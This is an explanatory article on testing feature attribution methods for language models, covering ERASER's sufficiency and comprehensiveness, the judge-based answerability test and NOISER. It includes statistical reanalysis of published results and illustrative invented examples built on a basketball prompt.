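# Evaluating feature attribution for language models by answerability and minimal retained tokens

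## What does it mean to test an attribution method on a language model?

Feature attribution is a way to explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to it. With a language model, the parts are pieces of the prompt. Developers use the scores to look for faults, such as an invented fact in a summary or a classifier that relies on the wrong words. Many attribution methods exist and they often disagree, so researchers also test the methods themselves. One common test keeps only the highest-scored pieces of a prompt and checks whether the model still gives the same answer.

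A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a longer passage, it adds a token to the text and repeats the computation. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compares ten attribution methods on a set of short factual prompts. One of these prompts, "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", is the example used from here on, and the model's answer is "basketball". An attribution method takes the model, the prompt and the answer, and gives each prompt token a score; a higher score means that the token mattered more to "basketball". If the model splits "LeBron" into two fragments, the tester can combine their scores into one for the whole word. Sorting the seven words by score gives a ranking, and the top-k% are the k percent of words with the highest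 scores.

"Mattered" must be defined, though, because a language model makes a separate prediction at every step. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, lists two decisions to make before scoring: what counts as the prediction (one token's score, the probability of a whole sequence, the correctness of the answer) and what counts as a feature (fragments, words, sentences, documents). Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, shows that leaving such choices unstated can mislead. On 120 trivia questions, when attribution covered the whole context, the model's own earlier output received 29 percent of the total score and the question only 25 percent. Those figures correctly describe what helped to predict the next token, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know which words of the question produced the answer. A one-token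 answer with nothing generated before it avoids this problem.

### How the methods produce their scores

Gradient-based methods ask how sensitive the answer's score is to each token's embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents that token. Input×Gradient multiplies the embedding by the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer's score changes as the embedding changes. This can fail where the model's response has levelled off: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then runs flat has a gradient of zero on the flat stretch, so the input that caused the climb gets no credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to repair this. Their method moves in small steps from an empty baseline b (for text, embeddings of all zeros) to the real input x and accumulates the gradients on the way:

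score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to F(x) − F(b), the whole difference between the model's output on the prompt and on the baseline.

Attention-based methods use the weights that a transformer, the standard design for language models, applies when it mixes information between tokens. Last-layer attention averages these weights over the final layer's attention heads, while attention rollout traces them back through all the layers to the input. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), which introduced rollout, found that raw weights were almost uniform above the third of six layers in its examples, which is a reason to doubt last-layer attention. *AtMan* (2023) points out that rollout ignores the output distribution, so by default it returns the same scores whether the output to be explained is "basketball" or "football".

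Perturbation-based methods change the prompt and measure how the answer changes. Occlusion removes one token at a time and records the fall in the answer's probability, F(X) − F(X without token i). LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), deletes random sets of words and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the word scores.

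### Why there is no answer key

Attribution methods can't be graded by comparing their scores with the correct ones, because nobody has the correct ones. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how widely the methods can disagree. For one film-review sentence and one model, a plain gradient method ranked "eastwood" as the most important token, Input×Gradient and LIME both ranked it as the least important, and Integrated Gradients ranked it near the middle. A developer who suspected the model of reacting to actors' names could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

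People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect labelled examples of correct explanations. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that researchers still cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results vary across tasks and models.

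Full knowledge of the model would not always help either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), where both inputs have a baseline of 0 and their actual values are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to x₁, because the smaller input determines the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be changed from baseline to actual values, attributes half to each. The function is fully known, yet Sundararajan and colleagues still call the preference for one answer "somewhat subjective".

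Bastings and colleagues created a partial exception by inserting special tokens into training texts, making those tokens determine the label, and training classifiers on data that included these texts. The classifiers scored close to 100 percent on test texts where only the inserted tokens revealed the label, while otherwise identical classifiers trained without the modified data scored 50 percent, which is chance. The inserted tokens therefore had to be the important ones, and a good attribution method had to rank them first. Some popular configurations did badly even when the inserted cue was simple. This is a strong test, but it requires training a model for the purpose and covers only the kinds of cue that somebody thought to insert. It cannot provide the correct scores for the basketball prompt in a model that somebody else trained.

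### Faithful, plausible, or useful for prediction

Without an answer key, a tester has to decide which property to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the model's outputs with the explanation's help. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes the basic test, forward simulation, in which a person sees the input and the explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct.

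When a model is right for a bad reason, some of the three properties can hold without the others. Suppose a model completes "professionally plays the sport of" with "basketball" whatever name comes first. It happens to be correct for LeBron James. A faithful attribution puts high scores on "professionally", "plays" and "sport" and almost nothing on the name, which most readers would consider a poor explanation. An attribution that put everything on "LeBron James" would look excellent to them, but it would be false because the model gives the same answer for any name.

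Forward simulation does not separate these two explanations, because an observer who can see the full prompt will predict "basketball" with either. In counterfactual simulation, the observer studies the original case and then predicts the model's output on an altered input. Changing the name to Serena Williams separates the explanations, because an observer who believed the faithful attribution predicts "basketball", which is what this model will output, while an observer who believed the plausible one predicts "tennis".

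Such models are plausible. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 factual prompts that an older model, GPT-2 XL, completes correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably rest on shortcuts, such as guessing a nationality from the sound of a name. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier found a clearer case in a classifier that distinguished atheist from Christian newsgroup posts with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training texts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation looked absurd, which was useful because it revealed a fault in the classifier and its data.

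Researchers disagree about how closely simulatability tracks faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which only humans or language models predict the output. Jacovi and Goldberg are warier of any test that relies on a user's success at a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would perform better, even though every highlight would be unfaithful. The basketball case suggests that the warier view is right, at least for single prompts, because the observer brings knowledge about LeBron James that the explained model may never have used.

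### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The most widely used formulas for faithfulness do not use human observers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two of them in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let s(x) be the probability that the explained model assigns to its original answer when given the full prompt x. The answer stays fixed when the prompt changes.

sufficiency = s(x) − s(kept tokens only)

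comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without those tokens)

Sufficiency is the loss of confidence when the model receives only the top-ranked tokens. If those tokens carry the evidence, the loss is small, so a lower sufficiency value is better. Comprehensiveness is the loss of confidence when only those tokens are removed, and a higher value is better.

The probabilities in the table below are invented for illustration. The model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.90 given the full prompt, and each of three hypothetical methods selects three of the prompt's seven words.

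| Words ranked highest | s(kept only) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | s(without them) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron, James, sport | 0.82 | 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 |
| LeBron, plays, sport | 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| professionally, the, of | 0.06 | 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 |

The middle row shows why one formula is not enough. The words "LeBron", "plays" and "sport" are sufficient, since they support the answer almost as well as the words in the top row. But removing them leaves "James", which still leads this made-up model towards basketball, so they are not the only evidence it had for the answer.

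Either value can be negative. A sufficiency of −0.05 would mean the model was more confident on the fragment than on the full prompt, and DeYoung and colleagues recorded negative values.

Attribution methods rank tokens rather than select a fixed set, so the tester must also choose a cutoff. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and average the results, so that no single cutoff decides the outcome. The average text length in their datasets ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens. The scheme barely works on a seven-word prompt, where 10 percent is less than one word, 20 percent is 1.4 words and 50 percent is 3.5, so the score depends on how the tester rounds.

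The direction of the sufficiency scale regularly confuses readers because lower is better in some papers and higher is better in others. On e-SNLI, an ERASER dataset of short sentence pairs, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, LIME 0.389 and a random ordering of the tokens 0.487. Lower is better here, so attention did worse than chance, but a reader who assumed the opposite would rank it first. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tests six language models, still treats lower sufficiency as better. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues use a softened version that starts from one minus the loss, so higher is better. It helps to check the direction of the scale before comparing figures from two papers.

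ERASER's results also show that a more plausible attribution can be less faithful. Its datasets include passages that human annotators marked as the evidence for each label. On film reviews, attention agreed with the annotators better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129), which measures how much the model's confidence depended on the selected text.

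### Who receives the kept tokens

Both ERASER formulas feed the shortened text back to the model being explained. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues instead proposed an answerability test, in which a second language model, the judge, sees only the kept words and guesses the missing one. They present this as a measure of plausibility that stands in for human opinion. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a wider shift toward replacing human observers with language models, because studies with people do not scale, and the answerability test is part of that shift.

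For the model that says "basketball" after any name, the test result can depend on whether the explained model or a separate judge reads the retained tokens. The false attribution keeps "LeBron James". Given only those two words, the explained model has lost the cue it relied on, so its confidence in "basketball" should drop and the sufficiency value should reveal the error. A judge that knows who LeBron James is will say "basketball", so the false attribution passes. The results tend to reverse with the faithful attribution, which keeps "professionally plays sport", because the explained model keeps its answer while the judge has to guess the sport.

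This seems to favour the explained model, whose behaviour is in question, but that model may handle fragments poorly. "LeBron James sport" is not a sentence, and a model may become less confident because the text is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same worry about altered images in 2017. A judge model can be told that it is seeing fragments of a longer prompt and so handle them better, but it may be able to answer without them. A tester therefore has to choose between these two sources of error.

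## How does the answerability test work, and what did it first show?

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues published the answerability test in April 2025 together with NOISER, a new attribution method, and used the test to compare NOISER with nine older methods. Annotators marked the important words for ERASER, but nobody has done so for thousands of next-word predictions. A judge model makes a comparison of that size practical without such annotations. The main experiment covered six explained models and ten methods, and it required up to 47,900 answers from the judge, one for each set of kept words.

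### From attribution scores to a judged answer

The test repeats one procedure for every prompt:

1. The attribution method scores each token of the prompt by its importance to the original answer.
2. The tester adds up the scores of fragments that belong to the same word.
3. The tester sorts the words by score and keeps the top 50 percent.
4. The judge receives the kept words and returns a single word.
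5. The tester compares that word with the original answer.

The judge is Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), between 8 and 140 times as many as the explained models. Its instruction states that the words come from a prompt for a completion task, and asks for the most probable completion of the unseen prompt, in one word and without an explanation. The instruction therefore makes clear that the words are fragments, but doesn't include how many words are missing or where they stood.

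The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic for the basketball prompt.

| Word | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| LeBron ("Le" 0.16 + "Bron" 0.14) | 0.30 | yes |
| sport | 0.28 | yes |
| James | 0.22 | yes |
| plays | 0.08 | yes |
| professionally | 0.06 | no |
| of | 0.04 | no |
| the | 0.02 | no |

Half of the seven words in this example rounds up to four. The judge receives "LeBron", "James", "plays" and "sport". If it returns "basketball", the prompt counts as answered.

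Ghasemi Madani and colleagues report two numbers for each method. Let N be the number of prompts. For prompt i, let cᵢ be 1 if the judge gives the original answer and 0 otherwise, and let mᵢ be the sum of the scores on the kept words, which is 0.88 in the table above.

answerability rate = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ

answerability score = (1/N) × Σ cᵢmᵢ

A correct answer to the basketball prompt adds 1 to the sum for the rate and 0.88 to the sum for the score. A wrong answer adds nothing to either. The rate depends only on which words the method puts in the top half, while the score also depends on the numbers the method assigns to those words. A different method ranks first on each measure.

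### How NOISER scores tokens

NOISER is a perturbation-based method that adds random noise to the embedding of one token at a time, instead of deleting the token as occlusion does, because deletion leaves odd text. The more the noise degrades the model's prediction, the higher the token's score. The noise has to stay small, or the altered input would be as odd as text with a word deleted. So the method finds, for each token, the largest noise multiplier k at which the model still gives its original answer, and then applies the smallest of these multipliers to every token. Suppose the model still answers "basketball" with noise on "LeBron" up to k = 0.02 and with noise on "the" up to k = 0.30. NOISER uses 0.02 for both, so the answer doesn't change in either case, and the tokens differ only in how far their noise shifts the model's output. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also tried a bound that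 needs no search. A noise vector with d independent standard normal components has an expected length of about √d, so a multiplier of 1/√d (1/32 for an embedding of 1,024 numbers) gives noise of length about 1. On their own faithfulness score, averaged over the six models, the smallest-multiplier rule reached 1.81, the 1/√d bound 1.72 and unbounded noise 1.09.

### Choices that can change which words survive

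Adding up fragment scores affects the ranking. In the invented example, "LeBron" comes first with 0.30 because its two fragments count together. If the tester used only the higher fragment score, "LeBron" would have 0.16 and fall behind both "sport" and "James". When scores are positive, summing favours words that the model splits into many pieces. These tend to be rare words, including unusual names, and an unusual name is often the most useful clue for a judge.

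The gradient-based methods also need an earlier merging step, because they produce one number for each dimension of a token's embedding. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues built their code on Inseq, a software library for attribution on text-generating models. By default, Inseq merges these numbers with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which discards their signs. For example, a token with contributions of +0.3 and −0.3 in two dimensions has a sum of 0 and an L2 norm of 0.42, while a token with +0.1 and +0.1 has a sum of 0.2 and an L2 norm of 0.14. The L2 norm therefore ranks the first token above the second, the reverse of their order by sum.

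This matters most for Integrated Gradients, because its main advantage is that the scores add up to the whole change in output, and with L2 merging they no longer do. The repository's documentation doesn't cover whether the experiments kept the library's default. If they did, the weak results for Integrated Gradients apply to that version, and a version that uses plain sums might rank the words differently.

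Inseq normalises scores when it merges them, unless the user switches this off, but occlusion already yields one number per token, so Inseq leaves its scores unscaled. The answerability code also has a `--norm` option, documented as a normalisation method for importance scores that should be set only for NOISER. Read literally, this means NOISER's scores went through a scaling step that the other methods' scores did not. The option may instead select the bound on the noise, since two of the bounds in the NOISER experiments use vector norms. The documentation supports either reading. In both cases the answerability rate is unaffected, because scaling all of a prompt's scores by the same positive number cannot change their ranking, but the answerability score could change.

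The documentation also doesn't specify the order in which the judge sees the words, and the instruction calls them only a "set". Order probably matters little for "LeBron", "James", "plays" and "sport", but it matters more in a prompt about one king succeeding another, where "Henry succeeded Edward" and "Edward succeeded Henry" use the same words and call for different dates. Sorting the words by score would also give the judge some of the method's ranking. It would be better for any repeat of the test to keep the words in prompt order and report having done so.

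### Results on factual prompts

The main experiment used the Known facts dataset, 1,208 short prompts like the basketball one, which Kevin Meng and colleagues compiled to study how GPT models store facts. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues explained predictions from Qwen2 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, Llama 3 with 8 billion, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. For each model, they used only the prompts it completed correctly, which left 661 for the smallest model and 875 for Llama 3 8B.

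This filter makes the results easier to interpret, since every original answer is also the true one. But true answers are also the easiest for a judge to supply from its own knowledge. The filter also gives each model its own set of prompts. The smallest model probably knows the more famous facts, which are also easier for the judge, so its higher rates are not evidence that attribution works better on small models. Comparing methods on the same model avoids the problem of differing prompts.

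The table gives averages over the six models. It includes three methods not yet described. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the tokens. SHAP estimates each token's average effect across many combinations of tokens. Sequential Integrated Gradients applies the Integrated Gradients calculation to one word at a time while the rest of the sentence stays intact. The table omits attention rollout, which had rates between 8 and 27 percent depending on the model, because its published average does not match its rates for the six models.

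| Method | Rate, judge's top answer | Rate, judge's top five | Score, judge's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 51% | 63% | 0.356 |
| NOISER | 45% | 60% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 39% | 53% | 0.278 |
| Input×Gradient | 31% | 49% | 0.226 |
| Last-layer attention | 31% | 43% | 0.168 |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 48% | 0.206 |
| SHAP | 22% | 41% | 0.150 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20% | 41% | 0.139 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 18% | 35% | 0.127 |

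Occlusion is the simplest method in the comparison and has the highest rate. Its score most resembles what the judge needs, because if one language model does much worse without a word, that word is likely to help another. Occlusion also came first in a follow-up experiment on how few tokens the judge needs.

NOISER has the highest answerability score, and occlusion has the highest answerability rate. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues describe this split accurately when they discuss the results, but they conclude that NOISER consistently beats the existing methods in faithfulness and in answerability rate. Their table does not support the claim about the rate, since occlusion is ahead by about six points on average and leads on five of the six models. The abstract refers only to "answerability", which is defensible if it means the score.

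The results behind these averages also varied widely between models. Last-layer attention had a rate of 48 percent on Llama 3.2 1B, one point behind occlusion and 11 points ahead of NOISER, but only 10 percent on Qwen2 1.5B. LIME narrowly beat NOISER on both Gemma models but trailed it by 18 points on Qwen2 0.5B. For a developer who wants to explain one model, the figures for that model, or the most closely related model tested, are more useful than the average.

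The test is more lenient when any of the judge's top five predictions can match the original answer. Under strict matching, a judge that answers "soccer" fails if the original answer was "football", but "football" may be among its other four predictions. All the rates rise, and the weaker methods gain most in proportion. SHAP goes from 22 to 41 percent, while occlusion goes from 51 to 63 percent. One explanation is that the weaker methods' words often indicate the kind of answer but not the answer itself. The judge can infer from "professionally", "plays" and "sport" that it should name a sport, and five guesses cover most of the popular ones. The extra successes are therefore less informative about the ranking than the original ones. The order of the top four methods does not change.

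Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also tested prompts from the LongRA dataset, which contain a deliberate distraction. In one, a traveller lands in Japan, changes money, falls asleep, has a bad dream about a grandmother and is finally "staying in the capital", where the model should continue with "Tokyo". The bracketed dream has no bearing on the answer, so a good attribution method should give it a low score. On the country-and-capital prompts, NOISER put more of its score on the country and the word "capital", and less on the distractor, than the best of the older methods. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on a judge and the prompts were built so that the distractor is irrelevant. However, it only compares score sizes, and a method can improve those without improving its ranking.

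### Which differences exceed sampling error

A rate measured on a few hundred prompts would differ somewhat on another few hundred of the same kind. This uncertainty is usually estimated by the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the rate and N is the number of prompts. For NOISER's 55 percent on Qwen2 0.5B, it is √(0.55 × 0.45/661), or 1.9 percentage points, and occlusion's 53 percent has the same standard error. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 2.7 points. A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as more than chance, so the 2-point difference between NOISER and occlusion is too small.

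The same calculation gives the following intervals for all six models, based on the published rates and prompt counts. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues did not report any intervals.

| Explained model | Prompts | Occlusion | NOISER | Occlusion's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 661 | 53% | 55% | −2 (−7 to 3) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 828 | 49% | 37% | 12 (7 to 17) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 774 | 54% | 43% | 11 (6 to 16) |
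| Gemma 2 2B | 830 | 48% | 43% | 5 (0 to 10) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 822 | 52% | 49% | 3 (−2 to 8) |
| Llama 3 8B | 875 | 50% | 41% | 9 (4 to 14) |

NOISER's only lead could easily be due to chance. Occlusion's lead is clear on three models, borderline on Gemma 2 2B and too small to trust on Gemma 2 9B.

These intervals are calculated as if the two rates came from separate sets of prompts, but both methods were tested on the same prompts. The calculation should therefore use the number of prompts on which one method succeeded and the other failed. A lead is significant if the lead in prompts, divided by the square root of that number, exceeds 1.96. The number cannot be worked out from the published rates, but they are enough to settle the two extreme cases. On Qwen2 0.5B, NOISER leads by about 13 prompts, which would be significant only if the methods had different outcomes on 43 or fewer of the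 661 prompts. That would be surprisingly close agreement between two methods that each fail on nearly half the prompts. On Llama 3 8B, occlusion leads by about 79 prompts. Even if the outcomes had differed on all 875 prompts, 79/√875 = 2.7, so the lead is significant regardless of how many outcomes differed.

These intervals reflect only the sampling error from the choice of prompts. The main comparison used one judge and one wording of the instruction, and changing either could shift all the rates by more than the intervals allow.

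### What the answerability score adds to the rate

NOISER leads on the answerability score entirely because of the size of its attribution values. By the formulas above, the score equals the rate multiplied by the average mass on the kept words among the prompts that the judge answered. Dividing the published score by the published rate therefore gives that average mass. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues do not report it, so the figures below are calculated from their table.

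Each prompt that the judge answered correctly from occlusion's words added an average of about 0.70 to the total (0.356/0.51), compared with about 0.98 for NOISER (0.438/0.447, using the average rate before rounding). If NOISER's correct answers had also counted for 0.70 each, its score would have been 0.31, below occlusion's 0.36.

The quotient falls between 0.69 and 0.73 for LIME, Input×Gradient, DeepLIFT, SHAP and both versions of Integrated Gradients, but is only 0.54 for last-layer attention. A method that gave every word the same score would put about half of the total on half of the words, so last-layer attention barely distinguished between words. That fits the finding in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that raw attention weights become nearly uniform in the upper layers. The lower quotient also explains why last-layer attention scored 0.168 and Input×Gradient scored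 0.226, even though both had a rate of 31 percent.

The quotient for NOISER on Llama 3 8B is harder to explain. The score is 0.486 and the rate is 41 percent, which gives about 1.18. If the mass were a share of the total, it could not exceed 1. Rounding does not explain the excess, because even a true rate of 41.5 percent would give 1.17. The quotient for the judge's top five predictions also exceeds 1, at 1.10.

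Negative scores could produce a quotient above 1. For example, if four words have scores of 0.7, 0.5, −0.1 and −0.1, the scores add up to 1, but the top two add up to 1.2. Scores that weren't scaled to add up to 1 could also produce it. Either way, NOISER's 0.98 does not mean that the kept words hold 98 percent of the importance, and one cannot safely compare it with occlusion's 0.70. Across the six models, NOISER's quotients range from 0.92 to 1.18, and those of the nine other methods from 0.47 to 0.83. This gap looks more like a difference in how the numbers were scaled than in how well the methods find important words, but the published material is not enough to settle the question.

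Even with identical scaling, the score would be easy to raise without explaining anything better. Take four words with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The top two hold 0.70 of the total, the same as occlusion's average. Now square the scores and divide by their sum:

| | First word | Second word | Third word | Fourth word | Mass on the top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
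| Squared | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | |
| Squared and rescaled | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

The ranking is the same, so the judge receives the same words and gives the same answers. The rate stays the same, but the kept mass rises from 0.70 to 0.83. Cubing the scores would raise it to 0.91. If occlusion's kept mass rose to 0.91 across the whole dataset, its answerability score would be 0.51 × 0.91 = 0.46, which is higher than NOISER's, even though the change adds no information about the explained model.

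Ghasemi Madani and colleagues regard high scores on the kept words as desirable, which is partly justified. People usually see attributions as coloured text, and an explanation that colours two words strongly is easier to use than one that tints the whole sentence. Spreading the score evenly also misrepresents the model if one word decided the answer. But when a model draws on six words about equally, a method that puts nearly all the score on two of them is wrong too. Its answerability score would still be higher as long as the judge could answer, because the formula doesn't compare the size of a word's score with the size of its effect.

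*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes a related fault in soft-perturbation measures of faithfulness. Methods with larger average scores may keep more of the prompt and so get inflated results. In both cases, the evaluation counts a feature of the method's numerical scale as quality.

A tester who wants a finer measure than right or wrong is better off recording the probability that the reading model gives to the answer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does this on the same collection of facts, but with the explained model as the reader. It replaces the embeddings of all but the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measures the probability of the correct next token. This probability distinguishes a confident answer from a lucky one, and squaring the attribution scores would not change it. For the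 published answerability results, the rate is the number to use.

### The missing comparison with random words

How good a rate of 51 percent is depends on how often the judge would succeed with the same number of randomly selected words. The published tables don't include that figure.

Random selection can do well on short prompts. Of the 35 ways to choose four of the seven words in "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", 30 include at least one of the two names. If either name is enough for the judge, random selection passes this prompt 86 percent of the time, even though it uses no information about the model. If the judge needs "LeBron" in particular, random selection passes 57 percent of the time (20 of 35), which is still above occlusion's average for the whole dataset.

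One prompt with a famous name is weak evidence about the other 1,207. The average random rate is probably well below 86 percent, because many prompts have less famous subjects or need both the subject and the relation. In this prompt, "sport" and at least one of the names appear together in 16 of the 35 selections, or 46 percent. Still, the calculation shows that the random baseline may be far from zero. The published rates are compatible with a baseline of either 15 or 35 percent. At 15 percent, nearly every method in the table would be better than chance. At 35 percent, only occlusion, NOISER and LIME would be better than chance on average, and Integrated Gradients would be considerably worse.

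A method can score below chance if it consistently ranks the useful words low. Last-layer attention, for instance, might concentrate on the end of the prompt and keep "the", "sport" and "of", which may explain its 10 percent result on Qwen2 1.5B. This would be worth checking, because a method that reliably picks the wrong words has a different fault from one that picks at random.

*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) includes a similar random comparison for diffusion language models, which fill in and revise many positions of a text instead of adding one token at a time. The experiment resets selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and checks how often the model then gives the right answer. On 50 development items and two models, one ranking scored each token by its direct effect on the current decision, much as occlusion does. Resetting the top half of this ranking gave an accuracy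 16.8 points above the average of five random sets of the same size, with an interval of 9.0 to 25.2 points. A second ranking, which measured influence in the other direction, did not beat the random sets. Raw accuracies without the random baseline could not have shown that only the first ranking helped.

The answerability test could adopt this design with little extra work. For a seven-word prompt, a tester can send all 35 selections to the judge and obtain the exact random rate. For longer prompts, five or ten random selections per prompt would be enough. The judge, instruction, number of kept words and word order have to match those in the main test.

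Choosing four words at random is different from giving tokens random scores and passing them through the usual procedure, because that procedure adds up the scores of a word's fragments. Suppose that every token gets an independent random score between 0 and 1, and that "LeBron", the most informative word in the prompt, consists of two fragments while the other words have one each. "LeBron" then lands in the top four 89 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent when the tester picks four words at random. A tester should therefore run both versions. The gap between them shows how much of a method's success comes from adding up fragments, and the higher of the two is the fairer baseline for a method whose scores are added up in the same way.

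Beating random words is still a modest achievement, because a fixed rule that doesn't use the explained model could probably do it too. A rule that keeps the words least common in ordinary English, for example, would probably select "LeBron", "James", "professionally" and "sport", and the judge would have little trouble with those. If an attribution method does no better than such a rule, its explanations may be readable, but its answerability rate gives no reason to think that they describe the model.

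## How few top-ranked tokens are enough, and does the usual procedure find that number?

The answerability rate is how often the judge succeeds when it sees a fixed share of the words. For each prompt, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also looked for the smallest share of top-ranked tokens from which the judge still gives the original answer. A method that ranks the useful tokens first should need few tokens. They present the average of the shares they found as the minimum top-k%, but their procedure stops at the judge's first mistake, so it can stop long before reaching the minimum.

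### The published procedure and its result

For each prompt and attribution method, the procedure has five steps:

1. Score every token once and rank the tokens by score.
2. Give the judge the full set of tokens.
3. Remove the lowest-ranked remaining token and ask the judge again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the judge gives a wrong answer.
5. Record the share of tokens retained.

A method's minimum top-k% is the average of these shares over all prompts, and lower is better. Occlusion needed the fewest tokens, followed by LIME and then NOISER, with LIME and NOISER very close. Occlusion also had the highest answerability rate, as Ghasemi Madani and colleagues point out. However, NOISER's answerability rate was about six points higher than LIME's.

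The description omits some details that affect the figures. It doesn't explain how to score prompts that the judge gets wrong even with every token. A tester could drop these prompts or record 100 percent for them. If they made up a tenth of the dataset, recording 100 percent would turn averages of 40 and 50 percent into 46 and 55, which narrows the gap but keeps the order. The retained share could also refer to either the last set that worked or the set one token smaller that ended the search, though the word "minimum" suggests the first reading. This procedure removes tokens, whereas the fixed-share test removes whole words, so if the judge really receives tokens, it may receive "Bron" without "Le". The documentation that Ghasemi Madani and colleagues published with their code covers only the fixed-share test, so it doesn't resolve these questions.

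### Three numbers that "minimum" could mean

The table below takes the invented ranking of the basketball prompt from the previous section and adds invented answers from a judge.

| Words kept | Which words | Judge's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | the full prompt | basketball | yes |
| 6 | all except "the" | basketball | yes |
| 5 | LeBron, sport, James, plays, professionally | basketball | yes |
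| 4 | LeBron, sport, James, plays | Lakers | no |
| 3 | LeBron, sport, James | basketball | yes |
| 2 | LeBron, sport | basketball | yes |
| 1 | LeBron | James | no |

The published procedure removes "the" and "of", and the judge still answers correctly. When it then removes "professionally", the judge names LeBron's team instead of the sport, perhaps because it reads the remaining words as "LeBron James plays for". The procedure stops and records five of the seven words, or 71 percent. But the judge also answers correctly with only "LeBron" and "sport", so two words, or 29 percent, are enough.

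Let n be the number of words in the prompt and Tₖ the k highest-ranked words. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- The **first-failure size** is the smallest k for which the judge is right on Tₖ and on every larger top-ranked set up to Tₙ. It is 5 in the example, and it is what the published procedure measures.
- The **smallest sufficient top-k set** is the smallest Tₖ on which the judge is right, whatever happens at larger sizes. It has 2 words in the example.
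- The **smallest sufficient subset** is the smallest set of words of any rank on which the judge is right. It also has 2 words in the example, unless some single word makes the judge answer "basketball".

The first-failure size is always at least as large as the smallest sufficient top-k set, which is always at least as large as the smallest sufficient subset. The last two differ if, for example, another method ranks "professionally" first, "LeBron" second and "sport" third, and the judge needs both "LeBron" and "sport". The smallest sufficient top-k set then has three words, but the smallest sufficient subset still has two, because it depends only on the prompt, the answer and the judge. The subset's size therefore can't be used to rate an attribution method, but it does show the best result any ranking could achieve.

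Overstating the minimum can reverse a comparison between methods, because it may not affect them equally. Suppose that with a second method's ranking the judge is right at every size from seven words down to three and wrong below that. Its first-failure size and its smallest sufficient top-k set are then both three words, so it beats the method in the table on the first measure (3 against 5) but loses on the second (3 against 2). Ghasemi Madani and colleagues don't report how often the judge recovers after its first mistake, so we don't know how large this effect is in their results. The order of LIME and NOISER is the least secure, because the two were so close.

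Above the first-failure size, adding more top-ranked words never breaks the judge's answer. Someone who wants a safety margin may therefore prefer this size, even though it isn't the smallest number of tokens that is enough.

### Why binary search doesn't solve the problem

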